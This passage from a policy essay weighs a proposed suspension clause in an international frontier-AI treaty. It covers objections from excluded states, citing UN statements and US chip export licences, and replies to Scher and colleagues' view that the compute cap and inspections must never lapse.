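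Shared testing methods could eventually help treaty parties agree on which models are too dangerous to export. But none of these reports mentions a limit on training or a duty to share AI with other countries. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained after the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

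### The excluded states

Excluded states could object that the clause leaves out the duty the leading powers care about most. Withholding $1.35 million would put little pressure on a superpower, and the cap would still prevent an excluded state from developing its own frontier models.

Several governments have already rejected that kind of dependence. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from September's General Assembly and Security Council meetings. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice-president said his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia". IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* reports that Malaysia's foreign minister objected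 to hosting data centres while others made the decisions.

Pakistan's position is compatible with a treaty that guarantees access. India's is harder to reconcile with the cap, unless the cap is high enough to allow the models India wants to build. The quoted remarks come from short public speeches and none addressed a suspension clause, so governments might take different positions in a negotiation.

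A recent American decision gives excluded states good reason to doubt promises of access. On 16 November the United States announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect three days later and exempted companies headquartered in the United States. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, but it also made supply less certain for these five countries, which were not its main target.

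The best reply to the excluded states is that a small remedy becomes serious when 40 states use it together. These states could also insist on receiving the first year's computing time before the cap begins, and on keeping some of the hardware in their own territory. Some could add mineral supply to the list of duties that can be suspended. At the UN, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa linked AI to their mineral resources. If a treaty obliged such countries to supply minerals to the leading powers, they could suspend that duty after a missed delivery of computing time without making AI more dangerous.

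Some middle powers may be open to international limits. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the 22 leaders who backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for testing included those of Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan. Britain and France did not back it. The leaders who did also asked for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways of evaluating models, but the call doesn't oblige anyone to provide that access.

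### Those who would allow no lapse

Scher and colleagues write that no state can be allowed to create superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the agreement. On this view, even a carefully limited exception to the cap would let states bargain with everyone's safety.

A clause that lifted the cap would also make it harder to justify the draft's Protective Actions, which go as far as military strikes. A state could claim that training during a lawful suspension violated nothing, and the other parties would have to argue about what the clause means while the training continued.

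The best reply is to accept the objection on the cap. The clause can forbid states from ever suspending the cap or inspections, and still let an excluded state withhold money or patent protection. Scher and colleagues could worry that governments would later try to add the cap to the duties that can be suspended. The treaty could require every party's consent to that change.

They also have a reason to want a limited remedy. Their draft penalises withdrawal, but they concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the NPT. A government that can withhold a payment when a delivery is missed has one less reason to leave. The remedy would do little to keep a government in the treaty if it wanted a superintelligent system more than the computing time.
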